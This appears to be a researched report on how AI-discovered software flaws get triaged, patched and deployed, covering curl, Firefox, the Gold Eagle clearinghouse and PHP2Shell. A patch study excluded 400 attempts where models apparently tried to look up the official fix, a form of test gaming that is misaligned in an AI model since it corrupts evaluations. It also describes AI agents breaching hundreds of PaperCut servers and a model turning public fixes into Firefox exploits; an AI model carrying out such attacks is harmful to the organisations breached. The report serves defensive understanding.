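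For a security team with too many findings to check, the order in which it checks them matters more than their exact severity labels. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude rated 438 findings medium or low, and the firms raised 38 of them, about 9%, to high or critical. A team that checked only the findings Claude rated high or critical would save a lot of time but miss some dangerous flaws.

### What curl's maintainers found

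curl is a tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Weeks passed without access, and in the end he agreed to let someone who already had the model run the scan for him.

*curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the resulting report, which arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team considered the fourth "just a bug". The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

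Garrity cites this case to support his doubts about Anthropic's true-positive rate. One in five is far below 94%, but the case tests how accurately the model itself labels findings "confirmed". Nothing in the account indicates that any of Anthropic's six firms reviewed the findings before the report reached Stenberg. Five findings are also too few to give a reliable rate, and curl was an unusually hard target because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes there over the previous eight to ten months.

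The three documented shortcomings are more informative than the rate. An outside firm might have reproduced the behaviour and passed all three as real, because only someone familiar with the project would recognise them as known limitations. The model and the firm could both describe the code's behaviour correctly without identifying anything for the maintainer to fix.

A larger batch produced similar results. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the maintainers worked "fiercely" for days to reach a first verdict on 45 reports. They confirmed five vulnerabilities, classed 36 reports as ordinary bugs and decided that three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and the AI's suggested fix would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities, 11%, was below curl's average for the year (Stenberg, 2026),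 so this batch may have been worse than most.

Stenberg's main complaint about AI used to be bad reports, but since around March 2026 his difficulty has been the number of good ones. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and most were long and detailed. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. For each report he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, find out when the bug had entered the code, write a patch and a public explanation, and correspond with whoever reported it.

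Ignoring the reports would have been risky. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl would publish its October release a few weeks early because one report had revealed "a rather significant flaw". Someone had to read that report to know it was different from the others.

### Gold Eagle and other attempts to speed up triage

Many organisations now run similar models over the same open-source code, and each checks its own results. A clearinghouse could collect the findings, check each flaw once and send the maintainer a single report. The US government launched one, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and participation is voluntary.

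CISA describes Gold Eagle as software that takes in AI-generated vulnerability reports, validates them and removes duplicates. It feeds VINCE, CERT/CC's existing platform for reporting and coordinating vulnerabilities. Automated tools analyse and rank the reports before CERT/CC's staff consider them for coordinated disclosure. CISA presents Gold Eagle as an addition to existing disclosure programmes. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA's instruction to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure".

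The arrangement still depends on people to review the reports. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts. Without more money, according to the article, reports could wait weeks or months for a review. This is plausible given Anthropic's figures, which show that its reviewers fell further behind even with six firms working on the problem.

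Experts disagree about whether the government should validate findings. Moussouris sees value in a clearinghouse that checks findings before they reach maintainers, if the government runs it well. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, thinks concerns about validation are "probably a bit outdated" because organisations have become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He would rather the government told people about serious vulnerabilities and what to do about them. Somebody still has to check each finding, even if Lorenc is right that most now hold up. Anthropic's queue grew even though more than nine in ten of the reviewed findings were valid.

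Gold Eagle will also receive reports of only some flaws. Lorenc expects researchers to keep reporting to vendors and maintainers first and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination. Companies may hesitate to share details of unpatched flaws without legal protection. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, called for clearer safeguards for companies that report voluntarily. The main law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire on 30 September, according to the Wiley Rein briefing. Moussouris also worries that a central collection of unpatched vulnerabilities would be an attractive target for hackers.

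Industry has started several projects of its own. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and Chainguard created Athena. Anthropic is supporting Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, in helping maintainers process and triage reports, and it shares a harness that sorts a model's findings before people see them. These efforts could save maintainers a lot of work, or add more places to send the same report. Lorenc predicts "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" and hopes the projects will cooperate with one another and with Gold Eagle.

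There is no public evidence yet that Gold Eagle has made triage faster. At the launch, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but it gave no counts or processing times, and coverage through early September added none. Aspen Digital (2026), a programme of the Aspen Institute, found too little public detail to assess how well the clearinghouse would work, especially on how it would validate and rank patches. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, because without one nobody would be able to tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

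## Writing, testing and reviewing fixes

In the bank example, the maintainer received a confirmed report on 12 April, finished a patch on 26 April and released it on 6 May. An AI system can draft such a patch in under an hour. The maintainer still has to check that the patch is correct and doesn't break anything, and decide when to release it to users.

### From a confirmed flaw to a release

The maintainer first looks for the cause. The library crashes when it copies a very long customer name, but the mistake may be earlier, in a function that should have measured the name's length but didn't. If three other parts of the library rely on that function, adding a length check only where the crash happens leaves those three vulnerable.

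Whoever writes the fix must decide whether the library should reject a long name, cut it short or set aside more memory for it. Any of these would stop the attack, but cutting names short might make two customers look identical to the bank's payment software.

The maintainer then runs a regression test, which repeats the attack against the new code. The project keeps this test to catch the flaw if a later change reintroduces it. The maintainer also runs the project's older tests to check whether the patch broke anything else. A second developer, if the project has one, reviews the patch and may send it back for changes.

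Many users stay on old versions for years, so someone has to port the fix to each version that still gets support. The surrounding code often differs between versions, which means rewriting the patch and testing it again. Companies that package Linux for customers do much of this work for that system. One of them, Red Hat, expects the challenge to shift from finding vulnerabilities to "absorbing and remediating them at scale".

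Finally, the maintainer chooses a release date. Some projects wait for their next scheduled version, and a flaw that affects many companies may require them all to have fixes ready on the same day.

AI has sped up some of the testing. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. They finished in less than a day and estimated that this would ordinarily take at least several weeks. They also gave identical inputs to different programs that implement the same protocol, since a difference in behaviour may reveal a bug. That took days instead of the usual weeks or months. These estimates come from the two companies that run the programme, but large time savings are plausible for writing test code, because a computer can immediately check whether the code runs.

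A person still has to make the decisions about intended behaviour, approval and release. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon judged that frontier AI helped much more with finding vulnerabilities than with developing patches.

### Code that an organisation owns

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, began fixing many AI-discovered flaws in February 2026. Anthropic had sent it a first set found by Claude Opus 4.6, and the collaboration led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's engineers then built their own harness on top of their existing fuzzing system and connected it to the process they used to track, triage and ship fixes. When they received an early version of Mythos Preview, they only had to swap in the new model.

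Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying the team had been "working around the clock" since February. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developer doesn't know about or hasn't yet patched, even if no one is attacking it. None of the 271 was rated critical, a rating Mozilla reserves for flaws that are public or under attack.

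Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. April's total included 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview and fixed in one release, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 were also found with Mythos Preview, but Mozilla fixed them in other releases.

More than 100 people contributed code to this effort, while others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla wrote that "every bug requires care and attention to properly fix." The increase depended on long days from a large team that knew the code, as well as on the model. Mozilla doesn't give a time per fix, but each of the 271 flaws took less than three months from discovery to release, because the work began in February and Firefox 150 came out in April. The 271 flaws are only those fixed in that release,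 so the share of the model's findings that Mozilla had dealt with is unknown from this count.

Companies that scan their own code have also produced patches quickly. Anthropic released a public test version of Claude Security to its enterprise customers around the start of May. Anthropic reported that within three weeks, these customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Over a longer period, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code immediately, whereas an open-source fix usually depends on coordinated disclosure and a volunteer maintainer.

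That explanation is reasonable, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. The figure of 2,100 covers an unstated number of companies, with no severity breakdown or count of flaws still open. Many of the patched flaws may have been easy to fix. The figure shows that companies with a public model could patch a lot of flaws in three weeks, but not that a typical flaw took three weeks or less.

Fixes can be faster still when the faulty code is new. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google's developers had introduced three of them only days before they were found and fixed. A flaw caught that early may not have reached older versions, in which case developers don't need to port the fix to them.

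A last-minute fix can still be valuable. OpenAI found a Firefox flaw during safety tests of GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate attacks on popular software. Five of the six Firefox entries were withdrawn, and nobody successfully exploited Firefox at the contest.

### Code that volunteers maintain

Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla has a large organisation behind it. Many other projects depend on a few volunteers. The following figures cover all severities in Anthropic's open-source programme:

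| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers seem to have fixed the serious flaws first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%. Subtracting these from Anthropic's totals for all severities on the same day gives 22 patched out of the other 1,066, or 2%.

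Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a severe flaw also dates from May, when 455 of the 530 flaws were still open. Its November dashboard gives no newer average. Anthropic calls the number of patches a lagging indicator because "patches take a long time to create".

The two sets of totals allow a rough check on how long patches take. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, the most favourable assumption for those early reports, 967 of the flaws (61%) would still have had no known patch after at least 164 days. The median time to a patch, across all severities, would therefore be more than 164 days, far longer than two weeks.

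Some corrections could weaken this result. Anthropic later removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals, so the May figure of 1,596 may include reports that Anthropic no longer counts. If it includes at least 338 of them, the median could fall below 164 days. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. The result doesn't apply to severe flaws considered separately, which maintainers appear to fix sooner.

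Reports are also arriving much faster than fixes. Between the two dates, the total number of reports rose by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. Patching did speed up, with maintainers completing 532 patches in those 23 weeks compared with 97 in the entire period before. Even so, the number of reported flaws without a known patch almost tripled.

The average project had received seven or eight reports by November and patched about one. Garrity found a similar spread in September, when the 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger covered 113 projects. Even eight reports may be a lot for a volunteer with only a few evenings a month to work on them, though Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in April. Anthropic is also only one source of reports, and some projects, such as curl, are much busier than average.

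Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Slower reporting protects the quality of the fixes but leaves the flaws in the software for longer. However, SRLabs, a security research company, warns that under heavy automated reporting, teams start trying to reduce the flow of reports instead of the underlying risk.

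From January 2027, Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines will add to the pressure on maintainers. If maintainers keep to their 2026 pace, many flaws will reach their deadline without a patch. Shorter deadlines may persuade companies to assign more staff to fixes, but they can't give volunteers more time to work on them.

Extra staff don't always make a fix quick either. In a later post, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif had found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release on 21 October, while OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others helped with research and technical support. Part of the two months went into preparing protections for users before the flaws became public. A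 volunteer project without such partners would have had to skip much of that preparation or do it alone.

### How good are AI-written patches?

A reliable draft fix would save maintainers much of the work. Early tests were encouraging. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams entered systems that found and patched flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11.

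Two months later, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that drafts patches, tests whether they change how a program behaves and revises them if they do. Google had contributed 72 of its fixes to open-source projects in six months, about three a week. Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, so the 72 include only patches that passed human review, unlike a model's raw output.

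A more recent study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found much worse results on difficult flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of Off-by-1 Labs, part of the password-manager company 1Password, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards that vetted defenders get. They chose six serious flaws in software such as Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. Each had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fix in training. Each official fix was complex, changing several files, functions or paths through the code.

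In some runs, the models had one attempt at a patch. In others, they could revise it after feedback from a checking tool, or explore the code freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, sometimes giving incomplete or wrong information about the flaw. Each model graded its own patches and those of the other model. The researchers averaged the grades and reviewed disagreements. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model seemed to have tried to look up the official fix.

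noze's *Model-generated patches* gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without changing other behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the successful patches were also fragile, blocking the example attack without removing the cause. In the bank's library, such a patch might reject the exact name the analyst tested but still let other long names overwrite memory. Hoodlet, who heads the group, says in eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* that only about 17% addressed the root cause after the researchers excluded the fragile ones.

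These results and DARPA's measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that AI got worse at patching. DARPA's figure of 43 counts every flaw that at least one of seven specialised systems patched. The 1Password figure is an average over individual attempts by two general coding tools, including attempts with bad instructions. It also comes from six thousand attempts on only six flaws, which the researchers chose partly because they were hard to fix, so it can't show how often a model would fix an ordinary flaw.

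Trail of Bits called the study "misleading", but the company had an interest in the outcome because the study criticises two patches from Patch the Planet. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, identifies arithmetic errors, inconsistencies and missing citations, including one to Meta's earlier AutoPatchBench. Hussain used to work for Trail of Bits, but readers can check these complaints for themselves. The complaints are good reasons to distrust the study's finer details, but the selection of flaws and the use of AI models as graders matter more for the headline rate.

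1Password accepted part of the criticism in a follow-up, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. It acknowledged that its constraints, such as default settings and cost limits, may have held the tools back, and suggested testing whether stronger verification would improve the results. It also published all 6,480 patches so other researchers can grade them again.

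A patch can pass the available tests and still leave the flaw in place. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that researchers saw AI patches stop a crash without fixing the bug behind it, and that benchmark scores often didn't reflect the difference. Maintainers therefore still have to read the code, even when a patch stops the crash.

OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, shows how many draft patches could soon be waiting for review. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes an automated system that found flaws, confirmed them, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote patches. One run produced patches for 948 flaws that could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. It cost $1.2 million in model usage, or about $1,270 per flaw.

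These 948 patches were drafts, and kernel developers still had to decide which to accept. If each patch took just one hour to review, the batch would take one developer nearly 24 weeks at 40 hours a week. That is manageable for the kernel because it has many developers, and employers pay a good number of them for this work. OpenAI describes the maintainers as "moving quickly" to patch the flaws. A small project would find a batch like this harder to handle.

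### Paying people to review

Funding can provide some of the hours that maintainers lack. Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, pays for security work in open-source software, including a security developer at the Python Software Foundation. Through Alpha-Omega, Anthropic also supports help with triage, which should leave maintainers more time for patches.

Patch the Planet also supplies people who write the patches. Trail of Bits committed its whole security research organisation to the first phase. Its engineers ask each project what help it wants, check every finding by hand, and write and test patches in the form the maintainers prefer. By 22 June they had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches. Many issues were still in coordinated disclosure, so these figures don't give a success rate.

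Outside engineers can take over much of the investigation and testing, but the maintainers still decide which patches go in. They have good reasons to keep that decision: they will have to look after the code once the engineers leave, and a newcomer may misjudge what the project's users rely on. Paid help is likely to save the most time when the same engineers stay with a project long enough to learn this. The June announcement doesn't give review times from before and after the engineers arrived, so the time saved is unknown.

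### Proofs as a partial substitute for testing

A machine-checked proof could remove another part of the reviewer's work. A test shows that a program behaves correctly for one input, such as a name of 500 characters, while a proof can cover every input within stated limits. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the person or model that wrote it. The reviewer still has to decide whether the proven claim describes the protection that users need.

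Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project.

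The proofs cover less than the term "verified library" might suggest. For one library, written for a family of processors called RISC-V, they show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger inputs, to programs that run several tasks at once, or to programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't.

A proof of memory safety also doesn't rule out other kinds of flaw. The wolfSSL vulnerability that let attackers forge certificates, for example, was a failure to check certificates properly. To rule it out, developers would have had to write down exactly what a valid certificate is and prove that the library accepts nothing else.

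A proof could show that no name of up to 10,000 characters can make the bank's library overwrite adjacent memory. The proof would fail if a patch blocked only the analyst's test name. The maintainer could rerun the check after later changes, repairing the proof where necessary. But a library that rejected every customer name would also pass, so the maintainer would still need ordinary tests to check that the bank could process payments.

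## Getting fixes onto the machines that need them

The longest wait in the bank example was the 30 days between the release of the repaired library on 6 May and its installation on 5 June.

### How the bank spends its 30 days

The bank's staff first have to find every machine that runs the library. They know about the payment servers, but a fraud-checking product the bank bought may contain its own copy, which the bank can't replace until the vendor issues an update. Some companies keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside each program, and can find the affected machines in minutes. This bank searches by hand and finishes on 9 May.

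The staff then test the new version on a copy of the payment system. Suppose the new version rejects names above a certain length, and a few old company accounts have longer ones. Payments to those accounts would fail, so the bank's programmers have to change the records or the code first, which takes until 22 May.

By then the bank is about to stop all changes for the end of the month, when employers pay salaries. Installing the library means restarting the payment servers, which managers allow only during maintenance windows, and the next one is on 2 June. The staff update one server that night and watch it for errors, then update the rest on 5 June, to limit the damage if the tests missed something. They also keep the old version in case they need to roll back, although that would restore the flaw.

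Copying the new files onto a server takes minutes. Nearly all of the 30 days goes on searching, testing and waiting for permission. In an emergency the bank could skip much of this, but it would run a higher risk of breaking its own payments.

### The faulty CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

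The update contained new detection rules. CrowdStrike later found that a bug in its automated checks had let the faulty file through. The company had also released the file without trying it on a small group first. Even customers who had chosen to receive new versions of Falcon late got the file, because their setting didn't cover detection rules. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one computer in a hundred, roughly 85,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped the release there. This step would have delayed the update by perhaps an hour.

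Running a fix on a few machines for an hour is enough to catch a fault like that one. Two more weeks of testing can catch rarer faults, such as the bank's rejected names. Whether the extra testing is worth the delay depends on how soon an attack is likely.

### Browsers, factories and hospitals

The same patch can take hours to install in one place and a year in another. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

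| Where the software runs | Who installs the fix | What usually holds it up | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | The browser's maker, automatically | The next release, then a restart by the user | Days |
| Cloud service | The company that runs the service | Gradual release across its own servers | Hours to days |
| Company network | The company's IT staff | Inventory, tests, maintenance windows | Weeks |
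| Industrial control system | Plant engineers and the equipment supplier | The next planned shutdown | Months, sometimes over a year |
| Medical device | The hospital, once the manufacturer approves | The manufacturer's tests, then taking the device out of use | Months |

Engineers can't restart the controller of a chemical process while the process is running, and some plants run for more than a year between shutdowns. Many operators keep these controllers off the internet in the meantime. That helps, but an attacker who breaks into the plant's office network may still be able to reach the controllers from there.

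Hospitals usually wait for the manufacturer's fix, because an untested change to an infusion pump could harm a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance encourages manufacturers to distribute a fix for a serious, uncontrolled risk within 60 days of learning about it. Hospital staff then have to find and update every pump, including those in use at a bedside.

### What the newest figures count

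Two annual reports from 2026 give the newest broad measurements for company systems. Both cover 2025, before the early-access programmes began, so they provide a baseline for measuring the programmes' effects.

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 13,000 organisations. Its patching figures are for CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The median time from detecting such a flaw to fully patching it was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38%. They also had more of these flaws to fix, which may partly explain the slowdown.

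The 43-day median and the 26% completion rate can't describe the same set of cases. If organisations had finished only 26% of their patching jobs, the median over all jobs would lie beyond the end of the data. Either the median leaves out unfinished jobs, or it counts smaller units, such as single machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the data, supplied by the security company Qualys, covers more than one billion records over four annual reports, which suggests that the median counts each machine separately. A company could then patch most of its machines within 43 days but miss a few, leaving the flaw only partly fixed.

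The other report comes from Edgescan, a company that tests its customers' systems for flaws. Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026) gives means for high- and critical-severity flaws, measured from first detection to a confirmed fix:

| Type of flaw | Mean time to fix | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and the interfaces between them | 54.8 days | 277 days |
| Devices and networks | 39 days | 267 days |
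| Payment card failures, all systems | 63 days | 267 days |

The 54.8 days for applications includes time spent writing fixes, because many of these flaws are in code that the customers wrote themselves. The device figure is closer to pure installation time, since vendors supply most of those fixes.

Edgescan's 63-day mean patching time covers only flaws that would make a company fail a payment card security scan, though some recent modelling of attackers and defenders uses it as a general figure. Edgescan notes that many of these flaws are very unlikely to be exploited. Companies have to pass a scan every quarter, and a mean of 63 days would fit companies that aim to be ready for the next one, regardless of what attackers are doing.

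All three means cover only finished cases, so the true averages are longer. At firms with more than 1,000 employees, 37% of the flaws found within a 12-month period were still open. Times also vary widely by industry, from about 55 days at software companies to 123 in construction.

Edgescan also reports that flaws rated very likely to be exploited by a common scoring system took a mean of 134.3 days to fix, compared with 210 days for those rated very unlikely. Both figures are far above the means in the table, which is hard to explain unless they cover a different mix of cases. The difference between them suggests that companies fix the likelier targets sooner, though 134 days is still a long time to leave a flaw open.

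*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. The survey covered policies, so it doesn't show how many businesses patch that quickly. Some may miss their own deadline, and others may patch promptly without a written policy.

### Attacks built from published fixes

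Slow installation matters most when attackers are quick. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* studied 52 high-profile flaws that attackers had exploited and found that organisations were slower to fix the flaw than attackers were to exploit it in 88% of cases, or about 46. Attackers had working exploits for half of the 52 before the flaws became public, so faster patching could hardly have beaten them there. Even if all 26 of those flaws are among the 46, organisations were also slower than attackers on about 20 of the other 26. Qualys sells products for fixing flaws faster. It also chose flaws that became famous because attackers exploited them, so the rate for ordinary flaws must be much lower.

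Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. Open-source fixes are often public before users receive them, but this patch gap used to be safe enough because an expert needed a long time to turn a fix into an attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, tested whether that still holds. They asked GLM 5.3 to turn fixes into attacks. The Chinese company Z.ai had released this open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, in August.

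The researchers tested the model against the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information available on the release date. It succeeded against all six. Opening a prepared web page would have exposed the files on a person's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

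Those numbers understate the cost of the experiment. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, much of it on building a realistic test environment, and an attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that. The published fixes weren't enough to attack the most recent versions, so the model also used a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, which should make the next attack harder. The same approach failed against Google Chrome after the researchers spent about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues don't find that very reassuring, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

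The result still undermines, in one respect, the head start that defenders get from having access to a model first. When a maintainer fixes a flaw with help from a restricted model, the published fix can help attackers find the flaw using unrestricted models. Users' protection then depends on how quickly the fix reaches them.

### PaperCut: four days from advisory to attack

PaperCut NG and MF are programs that schools and offices run on their own servers to manage printing. In August 2026 their maker had to fix two serious flaws in them. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers by luring them to systems it controls, reconstructed what one attacker did next. Times are in UTC.

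- 27 August: PaperCut publishes its security advisory.
- 28 August: the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026) treats every version before the second emergency patch as vulnerable.
- 31 August, 14:44: the attacker opens an empty workspace and downloads the advisory, along with the software from before and after the patch.
- 31 August, 18:39: the attacker takes over a server at a first real victim, in Australia.
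- 1 September, 08:30: the full campaign begins. It reaches 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 within an hour.
- 1 September: a notice from the security company Rapid7 warns that neither the first nor the second emergency patch fully protects, and that everyone needs a third.
- 2 September, 15:45: the last recorded break-in.

The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 servers. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside OpenAI's Codex harness. GreyNoise identified 395 of the victim organisations, in 48 countries.

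Server owners had four days between the advisory and the start of this attacker's work, about a tenth of Verizon's 43-day median. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) shows that even an owner who patched on the first day had to patch twice more. Repeated emergency patches are to be expected when a vendor writes a fix in a hurry, but they triple the work for a school with one part-time administrator. Some owners may have had no head start, because Rapid7 described the case as a zero-day that attackers were already exploiting.

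The attacker could have done much more with this access. In 12 organisations the agents gained control of the whole network, and in one American high school this took only seven minutes. In many others the attacker hadn't yet tried to go further when GreyNoise last checked. A filter run by Cloudflare protected at least one target. Owners who were too slow to patch often still had some days to clean up before serious harm, but only because the attacker was busy elsewhere.

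### PHP: the news got out before the fix

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run programs on a web server without a password.

- 2024: an outside audit turns up signs of one of the flaws. The security team can't agree on a safe repair, and nobody knows of a way to exploit it, so work stalls.
- 27 August 2026: after an AI-assisted audit produces a working exploit, the team opens a private advisory.
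- 25 September: developers propose a fix.
- 17 October: somebody tries to exploit the flaws on the open internet.
- 18 October: the fix is complete.
- 20 October: details leak, two days before the planned release.
- 21 October, 14:00 UTC: PHP releases the fix a day early.

The first part of this account comes from the PHP Foundation's statement, as reported by Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Most of the later dates come from Daubois (2026), *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, and the attempt on 17 October comes from Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

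Companies that package PHP for their customers need the fix early so that they can publish it on the same day, and everyone involved agrees to an embargo, a promise to stay silent until the release. On 20 October an anonymous post and screenshots of an exploit tool began to circulate. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Gooding (2026) reported in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo.

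For most of a day, website owners knew that a severe flaw existed but had no fix to install. Some of the advice they received was wrong. The most commonly recommended setting protected against only one of the two flaws. None of the articles Daubois read mentioned the stopgap that PHP's own advisory listed first for the other flaw. On 21 October, companies and governments protected hundreds of websites by taking them offline.

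When the patch arrived, other operators also struggled with the bank's first step. They "spent the day working out whether they ran PHP", where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A browser's maker can send an update straight to users, but PHP usually reaches a server through a Linux distributor or a hosting company, which has to build its own package first. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) discusses this difference with an engineer who worked on the fixes. Even after the package is installed, processes that are already running keep using the old code until somebody restarts them, so a server can report a successful update and remain open to attack.

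Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged nine days later that the world had largely averted the feared wave of break-ins. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses that tried to exploit the flaws between 21 and 25 October. Half of them sent only one request, and CrowdSec knew of no publicly confirmed break-in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks, but on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable.

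Fast patching may deserve some of the credit, but CrowdSec's main explanation is that no public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. The attacker who targeted PaperCut had a working method within four hours, while those targeting PHP were still experimenting after five days. Owners of PHP servers were lucky that this flaw was hard to exploit, and the next one may be easier.

### Ways to shorten the exposure, and what they cost

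**Releasing more often.** Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, but an attacker as fast as the one in Epoch AI's experiment could still be ready before most fixes are released. Suppose developers add fixes to the public code at random times during the week, and each fix goes out with the next weekly release. An attacker who needs 48 hours would be ready before the release for five fixes out of seven, and one who needs 12 hours would be ready for 13 out of 14. With daily releases, the slower attacker would never be ready in time, and the faster one would be ready for half of the fixes. But each release would get less testing, and companies that approve browser updates themselves would have to do so every day.

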